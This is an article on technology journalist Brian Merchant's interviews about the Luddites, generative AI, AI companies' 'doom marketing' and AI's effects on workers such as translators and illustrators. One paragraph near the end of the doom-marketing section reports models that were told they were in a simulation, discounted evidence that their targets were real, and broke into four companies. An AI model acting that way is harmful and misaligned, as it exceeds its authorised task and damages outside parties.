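# Brian Merchant's interviews and podcast appearances on AI and labor

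## The 2023 book interviews and the case for the Luddites

Brian Merchant is an American technology journalist who covers AI mainly through its effects on workers. Since 2023 he has repeatedly argued in podcasts, interviews and public events that AI companies sell their products with fears as well as promises, and that employers use AI to weaken workers whether or not it can do their jobs. The second claim draws on his reading of the Luddites, the English textile workers who from 1811 broke certain machines in protest at how factory owners used them. Their name is now used for people who dislike technology.

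Merchant's first book, *The One Device* (2017), was a history of the iPhone. He became technology columnist of the Los Angeles Times in January 2023 and published *Blood in the Machine*, a sympathetic history of the Luddites, that September. The Times laid him off in January 2024. He then became journalist in residence at the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry critically, to work on a project that Talking Biz News described as being about AI companies' business models. Since February 2025 he has worked full time on a newsletter, also called *Blood in the Machine*, which includes recorded conversations that he hosts. In 2025 he and the critic Paris Marx also hosted a weekly podcast, System Crash, until they paused it in July.

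Some of Merchant's interviewers press him much harder than others. Marx, who shares most of his views, has often had him on the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. They discuss the Luddites most fully in *The Real History of the Luddites* (Tech Won't Save Us). His later appearances include *Making Sense of a Pro-Tech Trump Presidency* (The Nation, 2024), *Will AI Kill Your Job?* (The Nation, 2025), *The Year in Tech w/ Jathan Sadowski & Brian Merchant* (Marx, 2025), and an episode about Apple (Marx, *Tech Won't Save Us*). Kelly Hayes, an organizer who interviewed him for Truthout, is also an ally. *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI* (Scientific American) and *Blood in the Machine* (99% Invisible) are introductions for a general audience. Merchant faces harder questions from Hendrix in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* (2023) and from Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy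 think tank, in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026).

| Date | Programme | Host | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2023 | Tech Policy Press podcast | Justin Hendrix | Fear as a way to sell AI |
| 2023, before the book's release on 26 September | 99% Invisible | Roman Mars | The Luddites |
| 2023 | Science, Quickly, from Scientific American | Sophie Bushwick | The Luddites and generative AI |
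| 28 September 2023 | Tech Won't Save Us | Paris Marx | The Luddites |
| After January 2024 | Movement Memos, from Truthout | Kelly Hayes | What organizers can learn from the Luddites |
| 14 November 2024 | Tech Won't Save Us | Paris Marx | The US election and the technology industry |
| 4 September 2025 | Tech Won't Save Us | Paris Marx | AI and jobs |
| 24 December 2025 | Tech Won't Save Us | Paris Marx | The year in technology |
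| 30 April 2026 | Tech Won't Save Us | Paris Marx | Tim Cook's record at Apple |
| 31 July 2026 | The World Unpacked | Jon Bateman | The Luddites, AI and work |

### From the cottage to the gallows

Merchant's account on Tech Won't Save Us in September 2023 begins with the "domestic system", under which English cloth workers had worked at home for about 200 years. A weaver kept a loom or two in the house, perhaps employed a journeyman, bought the raw material, and sold the finished cloth to a merchant at a price the trade accepted as fair. On 99% Invisible, Merchant said weavers worked about 30 hours a week, with children spinning the yarn and a small farm or garden on the side. This picture is flattering, as he partly admitted in NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026), where he said the singing and the trips to the garden belonged to "the most ideal of circumstances".

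Law as well as custom governed this trade. Old statutes required a seven-year apprenticeship and set standards for the cloth. The first factory owners gathered workers under one roof, split the work into simpler steps and added both new and long-familiar machinery. They argued that rules written for the old methods did not apply to them, which Merchant compares to Uber's attitude to taxi regulation. Because the machines required less skill, owners could hire children, women and weavers who had fallen on hard times. Merchant says the cloth workers most hated having to "stand at their command", taking orders from an overseer after a life of setting their own hours.

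Cloth workers first turned to Parliament, petitioning it through the first decade of the 1800s to enforce the existing rules and set a minimum wage. Some proposed a tax on machine-made cloth to fund aid for workers. They had few other lawful means, because the Combination Acts of the late 1790s had banned unions and working people could not vote. Parliament repeatedly refused them, and in 1809 it repealed the trade rules altogether.

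The raids began around Nottingham in 1811. The raiders acted in the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to a newspaper story that year, had smashed his frame with a hammer. Kevin Binfield, who edited an anthology of Luddite writings, told NPR that the movement had no actual leader and that a mysterious one was more threatening. The Luddites usually sent an owner a letter first, telling him to take down the "obnoxious" machines or expect a visit from Ludd's army. If he didn't comply, they broke in at night and smashed the wide frames used for stockings, or the gig mills and shearing frames used to finish woollen cloth, but left the hand looms intact.

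This selectiveness is the best evidence for Merchant's main historical point, that the Luddites objected to particular uses of machinery, not to machinery itself. He gave Bateman the example of the wide frame, a cruder version of a machine the knitters already used. A skilled knitter made a stocking in one piece on a frame at home. The wide frame let a less skilled worker quickly make pieces of cloth and stitch them together, but the stocking then came apart at the seam. Merchant also told Marx that cloth workers invented a device to measure the fineness of cloth so that merchants could pay more for better work, but the merchants turned it down.

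Merchant told Scientific American that the Luddites had about six months of success in winning back wages and conditions through their raids. He told Marx that they succeeded because many merchants and small masters had never wanted the new system. These employers had known the workers all their lives, and the raids gave them a reason to restore the old rates. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called the method "collective bargaining by riot". But a master who paid the old rates still had to compete with the larger factories, whose owners would not negotiate and asked the state for protection.

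The state sent thousands of troops and made machine breaking a capital crime. In Yorkshire, George Mellor, a young cloth finisher who had just completed his apprenticeship, led more than a hundred men against Rawfolds Mill, where the defenders shot at least two of them dead. Mellor and a few others then ambushed and killed another factory owner, Horsfall, on his ride home. Merchant calls this an assassination "in cold blood" and says it lost the Luddites much of their popular support. He says "dozens" were hanged afterwards, while NPR says "several". On 99% Invisible, he said that the men tried at York for machine breaking alone "were all put to death", which is probably too sweeping, since the authorities also shipped many Luddites to Australia as convict labour.

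Merchant blames the victors for what the word "Luddite" came to mean. Prosecutors described the accused as deluded men who could not recognise progress, and businesses have found that description useful ever since. As recently as 2026, the investor David Friedberg dismissed the belief that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea". Merchant concedes that his explanation can sound conspiratorial. He also doesn't need all of it, because the movement lost and its best-known leader became a murderer, which would have hurt its reputation even without the prosecutors.

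### "If! If! If!"

The passage of the Marx interview that bears most directly on AI is an argument between two friends, Mellor and John Booth. Booth was a saddle maker's apprentice and a follower of Robert Owen, the reformer who wanted everyone to share in what machines produced. He argued that machinery could be a great good, sparing people toil and paying for public works, if society "were differently constituted". Mellor answered, "If! If! If!" He said that society was not differently constituted and that he saw no sign it soon would be.

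The exchange comes from Frank Peel, who collected oral accounts of the Luddites after the events. Merchant told Marx that historians consider Peel's work flawed for that reason, so later memory may have shaped the wording, but Merchant's point does not depend on the exact words. He likens Booth to people who promise that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will one day fix the climate and reduce inequality, and Mellor to workers who see what AI is doing to their jobs this year. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Merchant objects that people who give too much credit to a distant benefit stop resisting a present harm, though he does not think Booth was wrong to hope.

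Mellor's answer works however good the machines are. Someone can believe every forecast about AGI and still ask who will own it. But Merchant's own history of the Luddites shows a limit to the answer, because Booth's "if" partly came true. Parliament later legalised unions and restricted child labour and working hours, and Merchant credits some of the Luddites with helping to bring about the first of these reforms. Booth, whom Mellor had talked into joining the movement, died at Rawfolds before any of these changes.

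### The comparison with generative AI

Merchant told Scientific American that the parallels between the Luddites' situation and the arrival of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request) are "uncanny". In both cases, he argued, entrepreneurs announced a machine that could replace great numbers of workers but was not "quite there yet". An employer could still profit from it by telling workers that wages had to come down because the machine would otherwise do the work. Merchant uses "leverage" to mean that the threat of automation shifts bargaining power to the employer even when nobody automates anything. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), a paper about AI and scientists, quotes an early version of this idea from Karl Marx, who in 1847 called machines a weapon that capitalists used against "the revolt of specialized labour".

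On 99% Invisible, Merchant compared Hollywood studios to the factory owners of the Luddites' time. Writers, then on strike, feared that studios would have AI produce a poor script and then pay a writer less to fix it than to write one. He said factory owners had done much the same. They could not get rid of the worker entirely, but they could make a "shoddy substitute" and pay accordingly. He also said that few power looms were running in England when the anger broke out, and that people were reacting to the looms' "long shadow".

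This is a persuasive account of 1811, and it explains why a worker might lose from a technology that does not work well. It is less reassuring about the future, because power looms did eventually displace the hand-weavers, as *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, points out. If the parallel is as close as Merchant says, the period of bluff came before real replacement, and workers would have been wrong to bargain on the assumption that the machine could never do the job. Merchant's words about machines that were not there yet also describe the AI of 2023. By July 2026 he was telling Bateman that AI's usefulness for writing code was hardly in dispute, though he still doubted how far automation would spread and whether it would be profitable.

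The comparison also treats several different trades as one. The stocking knitters of Nottingham were threatened by cheap, inferior goods made by less skilled workers. The weavers in 1811 were threatened by a machine that was mostly still in the future. The Yorkshire finishers faced direct replacement. Merchant imagines Mellor, who has just finished his apprenticeship, watching a factory go up that would do his work without him. "Leverage" describes the weavers' situation best and Mellor's worst. The effect of AI is likely to vary as much between occupations.

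Merchant thought the striking writers and actors would do better than the Luddites because many workers today have legal unions and the vote, while the Luddites had neither.

### What cut the weavers' wages

To show how the new technologies were affecting people's lives, Marx quoted figures from the book in which a weaver's earnings fell 44 percent, from 25 shillings in 1800 to 14 in 1811. Merchant gave Truthout a similar estimate, that many weavers' earnings fell by half within 10 to 15 years.

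The figure is hard to reconcile with Merchant's remark about power looms. If few of them were running by 1811, they cannot have taken enough work from weavers to cut the going rate nearly in half. Something else must have caused most of the drop, and the interviews suggest three possible causes. The first is the threat of the looms, which is what Merchant means by leverage. The second is cheaper labour. Once owners ignored the apprenticeship rules, more people could enter the trade, and the price of weaving would have fallen even without any new inventions. The third is the war with France.

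The war does not come up in the interviews with Marx, Scientific American or 99% Invisible. Merchant brought it up three years later, when he told Bateman that a wartime trade embargo, which kept English cloth out of the United States, was "one of the big reasons" for the uprisings. A weaver whose cloth can no longer be sold in America will earn less whether he works in a cottage or a factory. The embargo does not excuse the factory owners, and workers with no savings and no union were badly placed to withstand it. But it means that the 11 lost shillings do not measure the effect of machinery, or even of how owners used it.

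Two figures eleven years apart are not enough to determine how much each cause contributed. Yearly wage data would help. If wages were already falling fast before the embargo, the loss of trade cannot be the main explanation. If they held up until the embargo and then collapsed, Merchant's 2023 account needs substantial revision.

Merchant's case is stronger for the later period, when power looms did replace hand-weavers. Economic historians use the term "Engels' pause" for the decades of early industrialization in which output grew and wages did not. *Position* cites Robert Allen's work on the pause, then the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's argument that higher productivity brings broad prosperity only if it raises what an additional worker is worth to the employer and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share. The weavers lacked that bargaining power. Merchant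 says much the same in plainer words, but these scholars have no stake in rehabilitating the Luddites.

### The objection from long-run prosperity

The usual reply to defenders of the Luddites is that industrialization made the Luddites' descendants far richer. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on AI in industry, argues more generally that over two centuries each wave of automation removed tasks at one skill level and created tasks at the level above. Factories needed fewer operatives and more schedulers, planners and engineers. On this view, the Luddites were right about their own losses but could not have foreseen the gains to others.

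Hendrix put the modern version of the argument to Merchant in April 2023, five months before the book came out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been promising that AI would bring abundance and help end poverty, making the disruption along the way worthwhile. Merchant first cited two failed forecasts. Andrew Ure, an early theorist of the factory, expected it to become a fully automatic producer of endless goods. About a century later, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would struggle to find 15 hours of work a week. Neither happened. Merchant then granted that the economists' claim that the Industrial Revolution eventually led to prosperity was true "in some regards."

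He made two points against it. For decades, machines crushed child workers who had no protection. The factory also permanently changed how people work, so that someone in an office, or at home with a laptop, still answers to a manager who answers to another manager.

The first of these is strong. It accommodates the long-run gains that economists describe, but concerns the workers who suffered before those gains arrived. Engels' pause suggests that their hardship lasted for much of a working life, and growth after a weaver's death does not compensate the weaver. More recent evidence points the same way. *Agent Manufacturing* itself cites an estimate by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation accounts for 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups of American workers since 1980. They find that automation especially affects tasks that paid people more than they could have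 earned elsewhere. An apprenticed cloth finisher in 1811 had such a job. But the apprenticeship rules that kept his pay up also kept other people out of the trade and made cloth more expensive, which Merchant hardly mentions in these interviews.

His second reply is harder to assess. Many people do resent being managed, but Merchant told Hendrix's listeners that work burdens them "in much the same way" as it burdened people 100 years ago. That conflicts with what he says elsewhere about how much unions and labour law improved working life.

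In 2026, Bateman asked Merchant whether he was happy that the Industrial Revolution had happened. Merchant found this "really hard to answer" because history happened only one way. He pointed to a speculative essay by the law professor Miriam Cherry in which the Luddites win and technology continues to develop under worker cooperatives. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that with machines in small workshops under workers' control, England might not have reached "the same level of mass production", though he thought it could have produced enough. His real disagreement with the economists is over this tradeoff. He would accept less output in exchange for workers having more say over their work, while the economists would want to know how much less and who would have less as a result.

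When Bateman pressed him for examples of societies that had managed the bargain well, Merchant said that industrial history mostly "goes one way". His best example was the American car industry of 60 or 70 years ago, whose workers could afford houses and had good pensions, but spent their days on an assembly line under the kind of discipline the Luddites fought to avoid.

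## Two interviews on fear and hype as a way to sell AI

Merchant's history of the Luddites explains how employers can benefit from a machine that does not yet work well. In April 2023, he told Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, how companies selling AI benefit from making people afraid of it. ChatGPT had been out for less than five months. Sam Altman had just told ABC News that he was "a little bit scared" of OpenAI's technology, and Elon Musk and hundreds of AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Merchant now calls this way of selling "doom marketing", meaning that AI companies use warnings about their own products to convince investors, customers and governments that those products are powerful.

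### How fear sells

Merchant had first made the argument in a 2023 Los Angeles Times column, *Afraid of AI?* It starts with the claim that people want to try a product that might remake or ruin the world, and that each alarming statement brings more news coverage. He described to Hendrix a feedback loop in which the company makes an "apocalyptic pronouncement", it gets onto *60 Minutes*, and then Musk says that someone must stop it, which starts another round.

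Merchant doubted that curious members of the public would ever provide most of OpenAI's income. The company needed large businesses as customers, and their managers have their own fear, that competitors will adopt the technology. Merchant cites the historian David Noble, who studied the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s and found that managers bought the machines largely because they expected their competitors to, whether or not the machines proved useful.

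The last step concerns OpenAI's authority. The company began as a nonprofit laboratory, and journalists treated its statements as those of scientists. By 2023 it had a $10 billion deal with Microsoft and had stopped disclosing how its newest model worked, saying the model was too powerful to fall into the wrong hands. It could then present itself as the technology's safe steward while selling access to anyone for $20 a month.

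The first step has a timing problem. ChatGPT took off at the end of 2022, and the statements Merchant quotes come from March 2023, so they may have sustained people's interest but didn't create it. The second step mixes two kinds of fear. Noble's managers were afraid of their competitors, not of the machines. A company may buy ChatGPT because it expects its rivals to cut their wage bills, without believing that AI could kill anyone. Merchant links the two fears by arguing that talk of extinction makes the technology look powerful. This is plausible, but he gives no example of a company that bought AI for that reason, and his argument works better for warnings about jobs.

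He was also careful about motive, telling Hendrix, "I don't know whether it's conscious fully or not," and suggesting that a reporter find out what OpenAI's staff had been saying to each other. He had "no doubt" that many founders were true believers, though he thought that by then they had to know what effect their warnings had. His charge therefore doesn't require anyone to be lying, since a founder can believe a warning and still notice that it is good for business.

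### "Why now?"

Hendrix described himself as a fellow sceptic but offered a counterargument. He said OpenAI had perhaps been more open about the possible harms of its technology than any other startup, and had co-authored papers on disinformation and on jobs. Social media executives, he said, had needed about two decades and many congressional subpoenas to be as open. "Isn't this what we want tech firms to do?" he asked.

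Merchant agreed that OpenAI deserved some credit. But he asked why it was making its most apocalyptic claims just when it stood to make the most money, and why a technology that dangerous should belong to a for-profit company. If OpenAI believed its own warnings, it could have let academics study the system first or released it in a few small areas. Instead, Microsoft put it in its Bing search engine.

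Merchant later supplied an answer to the first question. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, quotes a blog post from February 2015, before OpenAI existed, in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". "A little bit scared" is mild by comparison. Altman's claims had not become more apocalyptic as the prospect of making money from AI got closer, but far more people were listening to them.

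The question about profit is harder to answer. Merchant's column reports Altman's defence that OpenAI should release its systems early so that it could make mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low". That is a reason to release a system soon, but not to release it to everyone with a web connection or to make money from it. Merchant's own proposal also has a problem. He wanted a controlled rollout but thought the technology "should still be open", and publishing a dangerous model would give it to the people a controlled rollout is supposed to keep out. The two demands are compatible only if "open" means that outside researchers can inspect the model.

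### Reading the press of December 2015

In December 2024, Merchant discussed OpenAI's beginnings on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast on which the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna debunk inflated claims about AI. In the episode, *AGI Funny Business (Model)* (Bender and Hanna, 2024), he and the hosts read from three articles about the company's launch.

The Verge had reported that Musk and his partners were forming a nonprofit "to stop AI from ruining the world". It quoted Altman as saying that many AIs in many hands would be safer than a single one "a billion times more powerful than anything else". Merchant thinks the single AI stood for Google. Musk had invested in the AI lab DeepMind, had tried to talk its founder out of selling to Google, and had fallen out with Google's co-founder Larry Page. On this reading, OpenAI was a "hedge against Google", and the story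 about saving humanity brought it publicity and recruits.

The founders' emails are good evidence for the rivalry. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That November, Musk wanted the launch announcement to appeal to the general public because there was value in "having the public root for us". Merchant believes that Altman professed a fear of AI to attach himself to Musk, but the emails don't show that the fear was false, since Altman could have written the same thing if he was sincerely afraid.

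The second article was Steven Levy's interview with Altman and Musk. In it, Altman said that because OpenAI was a nonprofit, it would be "freely owned by the world". Bender objected that this is not what "nonprofit" means, and Merchant pointed out that the promise had since almost disappeared. Merchant had a strong case, since investors by then valued OpenAI at $157 billion.

But the same interview is poor evidence of doom marketing. When Levy asked for an example of bad AI, Altman said the science-fiction scenarios were years off and talked instead about "massive automation and job elimination." Bender took this as marketing to companies that would be laying people off, although OpenAI had nothing to sell them. Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student, had told Wired that no AI could take over the world now or in the foreseeable future. Hanna objected even to this, because she thought it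 still treated a takeover as possible. If both the warning and the reassurance count as hype, it is hard to see what an AI researcher could have said in 2015 that would not.

Bender said that the third article, by Cade Metz in Wired, took "no critical distance". Merchant asked why reporters hadn't considered what the founders might want besides saving the world. But the hosts read aloud passages in which Metz says that Musk "may have selfish as well as altruistic motives" and explains how sharing research can help a company attract talent and compete with rivals. Metz still concluded that the project would be good for everyone, a conclusion that looks wrong in hindsight. Merchant accepted some of the blame for the press's credulity in those years.

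### AGI in place of a business model

*AI Generated Business* opens with a public event in 2019 where an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI would make money. Altman replied that he had no idea, but that OpenAI had made investors "a soft promise" that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, and Altman said he meant it.

Merchant argues that AGI served OpenAI in place of a business model. It gave investors a reason to keep funding the company, attracted engineers, and later helped sell software to large companies. Low interest rates made this possible, because in the 2010s investors had become used to funding firms such as Uber through years of losses. When ChatGPT became a hit, OpenAI suddenly faced huge computing costs and had to look for revenue quickly. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) draws on his report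 and concludes that fears of existential risk (the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future) accelerated the industry as much as anything did.

This is a convincing description of OpenAI before ChatGPT, but it fits the later company less well. According to Merchant's own report, OpenAI had $3.4 billion in annualized revenue in 2024 and earned money by selling software and access to its models. That is an ordinary business model, whether or not it covered the costs. The promise of AGI may still explain why investors valued the company at about 46 times its revenue.

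Merchant made a stronger claim when he returned to Kelly Hayes's podcast in the summer of 2026. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, he said that OpenAI's charter "explicitly defines AGI as something that will replace most meaningful work", and he called this "a direct sales pitch to investors". OpenAI's published definition refers only to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and "meaningful" is Merchant's word. His inference about replacement is fair, since an employer who can get better work from a machine has an obvious reason to replace people, but the charter does not mention replacing anyone.

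The charter also predates OpenAI's for-profit arm. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the charter's release in April 2018, and OpenAI created the for-profit arm in 2019. Investors may have read the charter's definition as a sales pitch since then, but OpenAI now relies on it less. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI.

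### Belief and commercial interest

People feared intelligent machines long before anyone could sell one. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines eventually "to take control". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines builds ever better ones. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls the idea a story that the AI industry has imposed, but it is wrong about the idea's origin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known living doomsayer, has no AI to sell. According to the New Statesman (2025), he was ecstatic about superhuman intelligence when young and only later came to fear it.

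Merchant accepts much of this. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, he writes that people in the industry were obsessed with extinction before the boom began, and that many put its probability at 10 to 25 percent. This makes marketing a much smaller part of the explanation for why people talk this way, though a company can still profit from an old and honest fear.

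In May 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport drew a similar conclusion in *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?* (Newport 2026). He calls the theory that doom talk attracts investment "partly true", noting that Anthropic first reached a trillion-dollar valuation after presenting its model Mythos as a threat to cybersecurity everywhere. But he finds a deeper cause in the subculture the companies' leaders came from, whose members multiplied the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. By that calculation, a very unlikely asteroid strike can deserve as much attention as a hurricane, and so can a superintelligent AI.

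Anthropic's warning about Mythos brought the company money but also had some basis, which shows how hard it is to separate a warning from an advertisement. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the Mythos announcement "strategic" and complained that Anthropic's limits on access kept independent experts from checking the company's claims. One outside body, the UK AI Security Institute, did test the model. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), in April an early version of Mythos became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

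Newport also objects that scaring people is bad for business. He cites a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 in which most Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, the reverse of a year earlier. He suspects that Wall Street told companies preparing to go public to stop frightening people. Altman had just written that "jobs doomerism is likely long-term wrong", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had called talk of an existential threat "ridiculous". Nvidia is doing well without such warnings, although some of its customers are the companies that issue them. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion.

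The retreat ended in June, when Anthropic published a report on AI that might improve itself beyond human control. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, accused the company of "doom trolling". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) observes that such warnings have not hurt business, and d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, discusses the company's warnings alongside its trillion-dollar share offering. But growth during a period of warnings doesn't show that the warnings caused it. The models became far more useful over these years, which is a simpler reason for customers to buy them.

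### "Why on earth are they still building it?"

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". His post had more than 26 million views within days, and current researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they shared his fear.

Coxon's post is especially awkward for Merchant because it says that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. A company that used doom as marketing would do the opposite. Coxon is one witness, and his colleagues confirmed their own fear but not his account of what executives say privately. Still, his account is close to the inside evidence that Merchant had hoped a reporter would find in 2023, and it counts against a deliberate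 strategy.

Four days later Merchant published a conversation with Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor, who had just written *End Times Fascism*. He still asked how much of the alarm was "more doom marketing". In *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say*, Merchant (2026) also asks, if the companies believe there is even an outside chance that their products will kill everyone, "why on earth are they still building it?" The conversation groups the companies with politicians and technology magnates who gain power by forecasting the end of the world and exploiting real crises.

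This is a better question than the one about marketing because it applies whether or not the executives are sincere. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* makes the same point. Newport argues that companies that believe their warnings must stop and try to stop everyone else, while companies that don't believe them are spreading anxiety for money.

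Altman's 2015 email to Musk contains an early version of the usual answer, that somebody will build it anyway, so it had better be us. The argument has some merit, since the world may be no safer if one careful company quits and the others carry on. But the history in Merchant's report counts against it. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI to get ahead of Google. Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic, and after ChatGPT appeared, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out a competitor. Each company that joined the race to make it safer gave the others a reason to go faster. Fear helped create AI companies as well as advertise their products.

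Merchant does not think AI will exterminate anyone. In the newsletter, he acknowledges that AI systems have hacked other companies, but says they did so because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". That is only partly right. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four break-ins by models whose testers had told them they were in a simulation. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their targets were real. People set the tasks and made the mistake, but nobody directed the models to attack those companies. These cases are far less serious than human extinction, but they weaken his assurance that AI does only what people direct it to do.

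### What Merchant got wrong about AI's progress

In 2023 Merchant told Hendrix that he was "intensely skeptical" that the technology was as powerful as OpenAI said. He conceded that software might be much more capable in ten years, but expected "a similar variation on what's here now", limited by whatever guardrails people gave it. His scepticism was reasonable for the ChatGPT of that spring, but it was a poor guide to how the technology then developed.

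METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) puts this at about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. The tasks are mostly software work, and succeeding half the time is not enough for many jobs. Even so, a system that can finish more than three working days of programming is no longer just the "text generator" Merchant described in 2023.

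In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the public, professional forecasters and AI experts had all underestimated AI, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The leaders' small error on these questions makes it harder to dismiss their claims as salesmanship. However, their forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check than their warnings about extinction, and accurate forecasts would not show that the warnings are right.

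Merchant's remark about falling use has held up less well. In September 2023 he told Tech Won't Save Us that consumer use of ChatGPT had declined for three months in a row. Those months included the school holidays, and the decline did not last. More than a billion people now use AI. But his point that most people would encounter generative AI at work, and have little say in the matter, did not depend on the figure.

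His clearest error came later, in 2026, when he told Hayes that OpenAI "absolutely" did not have "an actual revenue stream, an actual business model". Todd counts $100 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July of that year, and Merchant himself had already reported billions in revenue for OpenAI in 2024. He may have meant that OpenAI makes no profit, since he also said that it ran on investors' money and lacked a cushion like Google's advertising income. The revenue figures don't settle that question, because OpenAI's costs could be higher.

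### The bubble

Merchant's prediction about the industry's finances is more plausible. He told Hayes that most or all of the AI companies know they are in "some kind of a bubble", and that OpenAI could fail when it bursts. He saw OpenAI's suggestion that the federal government buy a stake in the company as an attempt to find protection.

Investors became much more nervous that autumn. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, to about 12 percent below its October record (*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, The Next Web, 2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November (*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) describes investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would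 pay off, which also worries Merchant. They also feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

A fall of this size does not prove there was a bubble, and it is very weak evidence about whether AI works. Share prices depend on what investors expect to earn compared with what they have paid. After 2000, many internet companies went bankrupt while internet use kept growing. If OpenAI fails because it borrowed and spent too much, Merchant will have been right about its finances, but its models will still be able to do the work he doubted they could do in 2023.

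## Two interviews on what AI does to jobs

Merchant's argument about work does not depend on whether OpenAI survives. He told Bateman in July 2026 that over 200 years of automation, the main question about a machine has been "what can management do with it", rather than whether it is powerful enough to take somebody's job. A manager might use it to justify layoffs, or to sell worse goods so cheaply that competitors go out of business.

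He had discussed the same subject with Marx in September 2025. According to The Nation, "Will AI Kill Your Job?" covered whether the AI bubble was about to burst and how bosses were using AI "to kill jobs and degrade work". The Tech Won't Save Us show notes direct listeners to Merchant's series of workers' stories, "AI Killed My Job", to groups such as the National Writers Union and Translators Against the Machine, and to a Stanford paper on employment published that week.

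Around the same time, Merchant told Charter, a publication about the workplace, in an interview that he did not foresee a "mass-automation, job-wipe-out event". He thought AI directly threatened a limited number of jobs and gave employers new ways to weaken everyone else's position. A year later, in *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, Merchant (2026) wrote that instead of replacing tens of millions of workers, AI was "mostly making them miserable".

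During 2026 some AI executives moved closer to his forecast. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly suggested that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Newport reports that Amodei now expects it to take over large parts of existing jobs instead, and that Altman said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse. Merchant would not find Amodei's new forecast very reassuring, because employers often split up a job as a first step toward paying less for it.

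### How employers use AI

Merchant does think AI replaces some people outright, chiefly illustrators, copywriters and translators. The losses begin with work the public never sees. Magazine and book covers often don't pay an illustrator's rent, so many also draw for ad agencies, marketing firms and companies that need pictures for internal presentations. An AI image that is 60 or 70 percent as good is good enough for a presentation, because nobody outside the company will see it and complain. Illustrators and copywriters tell Merchant that this kind of work has fallen most. Even if magazines keep hiring people to draw their covers, fewer illustrators may be able to afford to stay in the trade.

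AI often lowers translators' pay without eliminating their work. It produces a draft and the translator checks it, which the employer can describe as a less skilled job. Merchant calls this classic deskilling, which means splitting or simplifying skilled work so that less skilled, cheaper workers can do it. Julian Pintat, a freelance English-to-German translator with a 15-year career, specialised in fields such as medical technology. In the operating manual for an oil rig, the AI translated "scale", a mineral deposit, as a musical scale in one place and a weighing device in another. Pintat, whose income has halved, says fixing such mistakes makes up 95 percent of his work and often takes longer than translating from scratch.

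His case doesn't quite fit the definition. A checker needs most of a translator's knowledge to notice that the manual means a mineral deposit. Pintat's pay has fallen as if the job had become easier, although it still needs the same skill. Merchant told Charter that firms still need people to edit the output or "duct tape" it into existing systems, but call the work unskilled and pay less for it. Firms can do this if clients can't judge the German, or if translators have too little other work to refuse the job. If enough translators quit, the rate for good checking might recover.

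Leverage affects people who still have their jobs. A manager who can point to "the AI waiting at the gate", as Merchant put it to Bateman, can demand faster work and discourage anyone from asking for a raise or organising. This is the hardest of his mechanisms to document, because there is no record of the raises people decide not to ask for. Semafor's *AI set to transform white-collar jobs, report finds* (2025) reported one possible sign of it, that the consulting firms McKinsey and BCG had frozen entry-level salaries. But the firms might have frozen pay because they needed fewer juniors, or just to save money.

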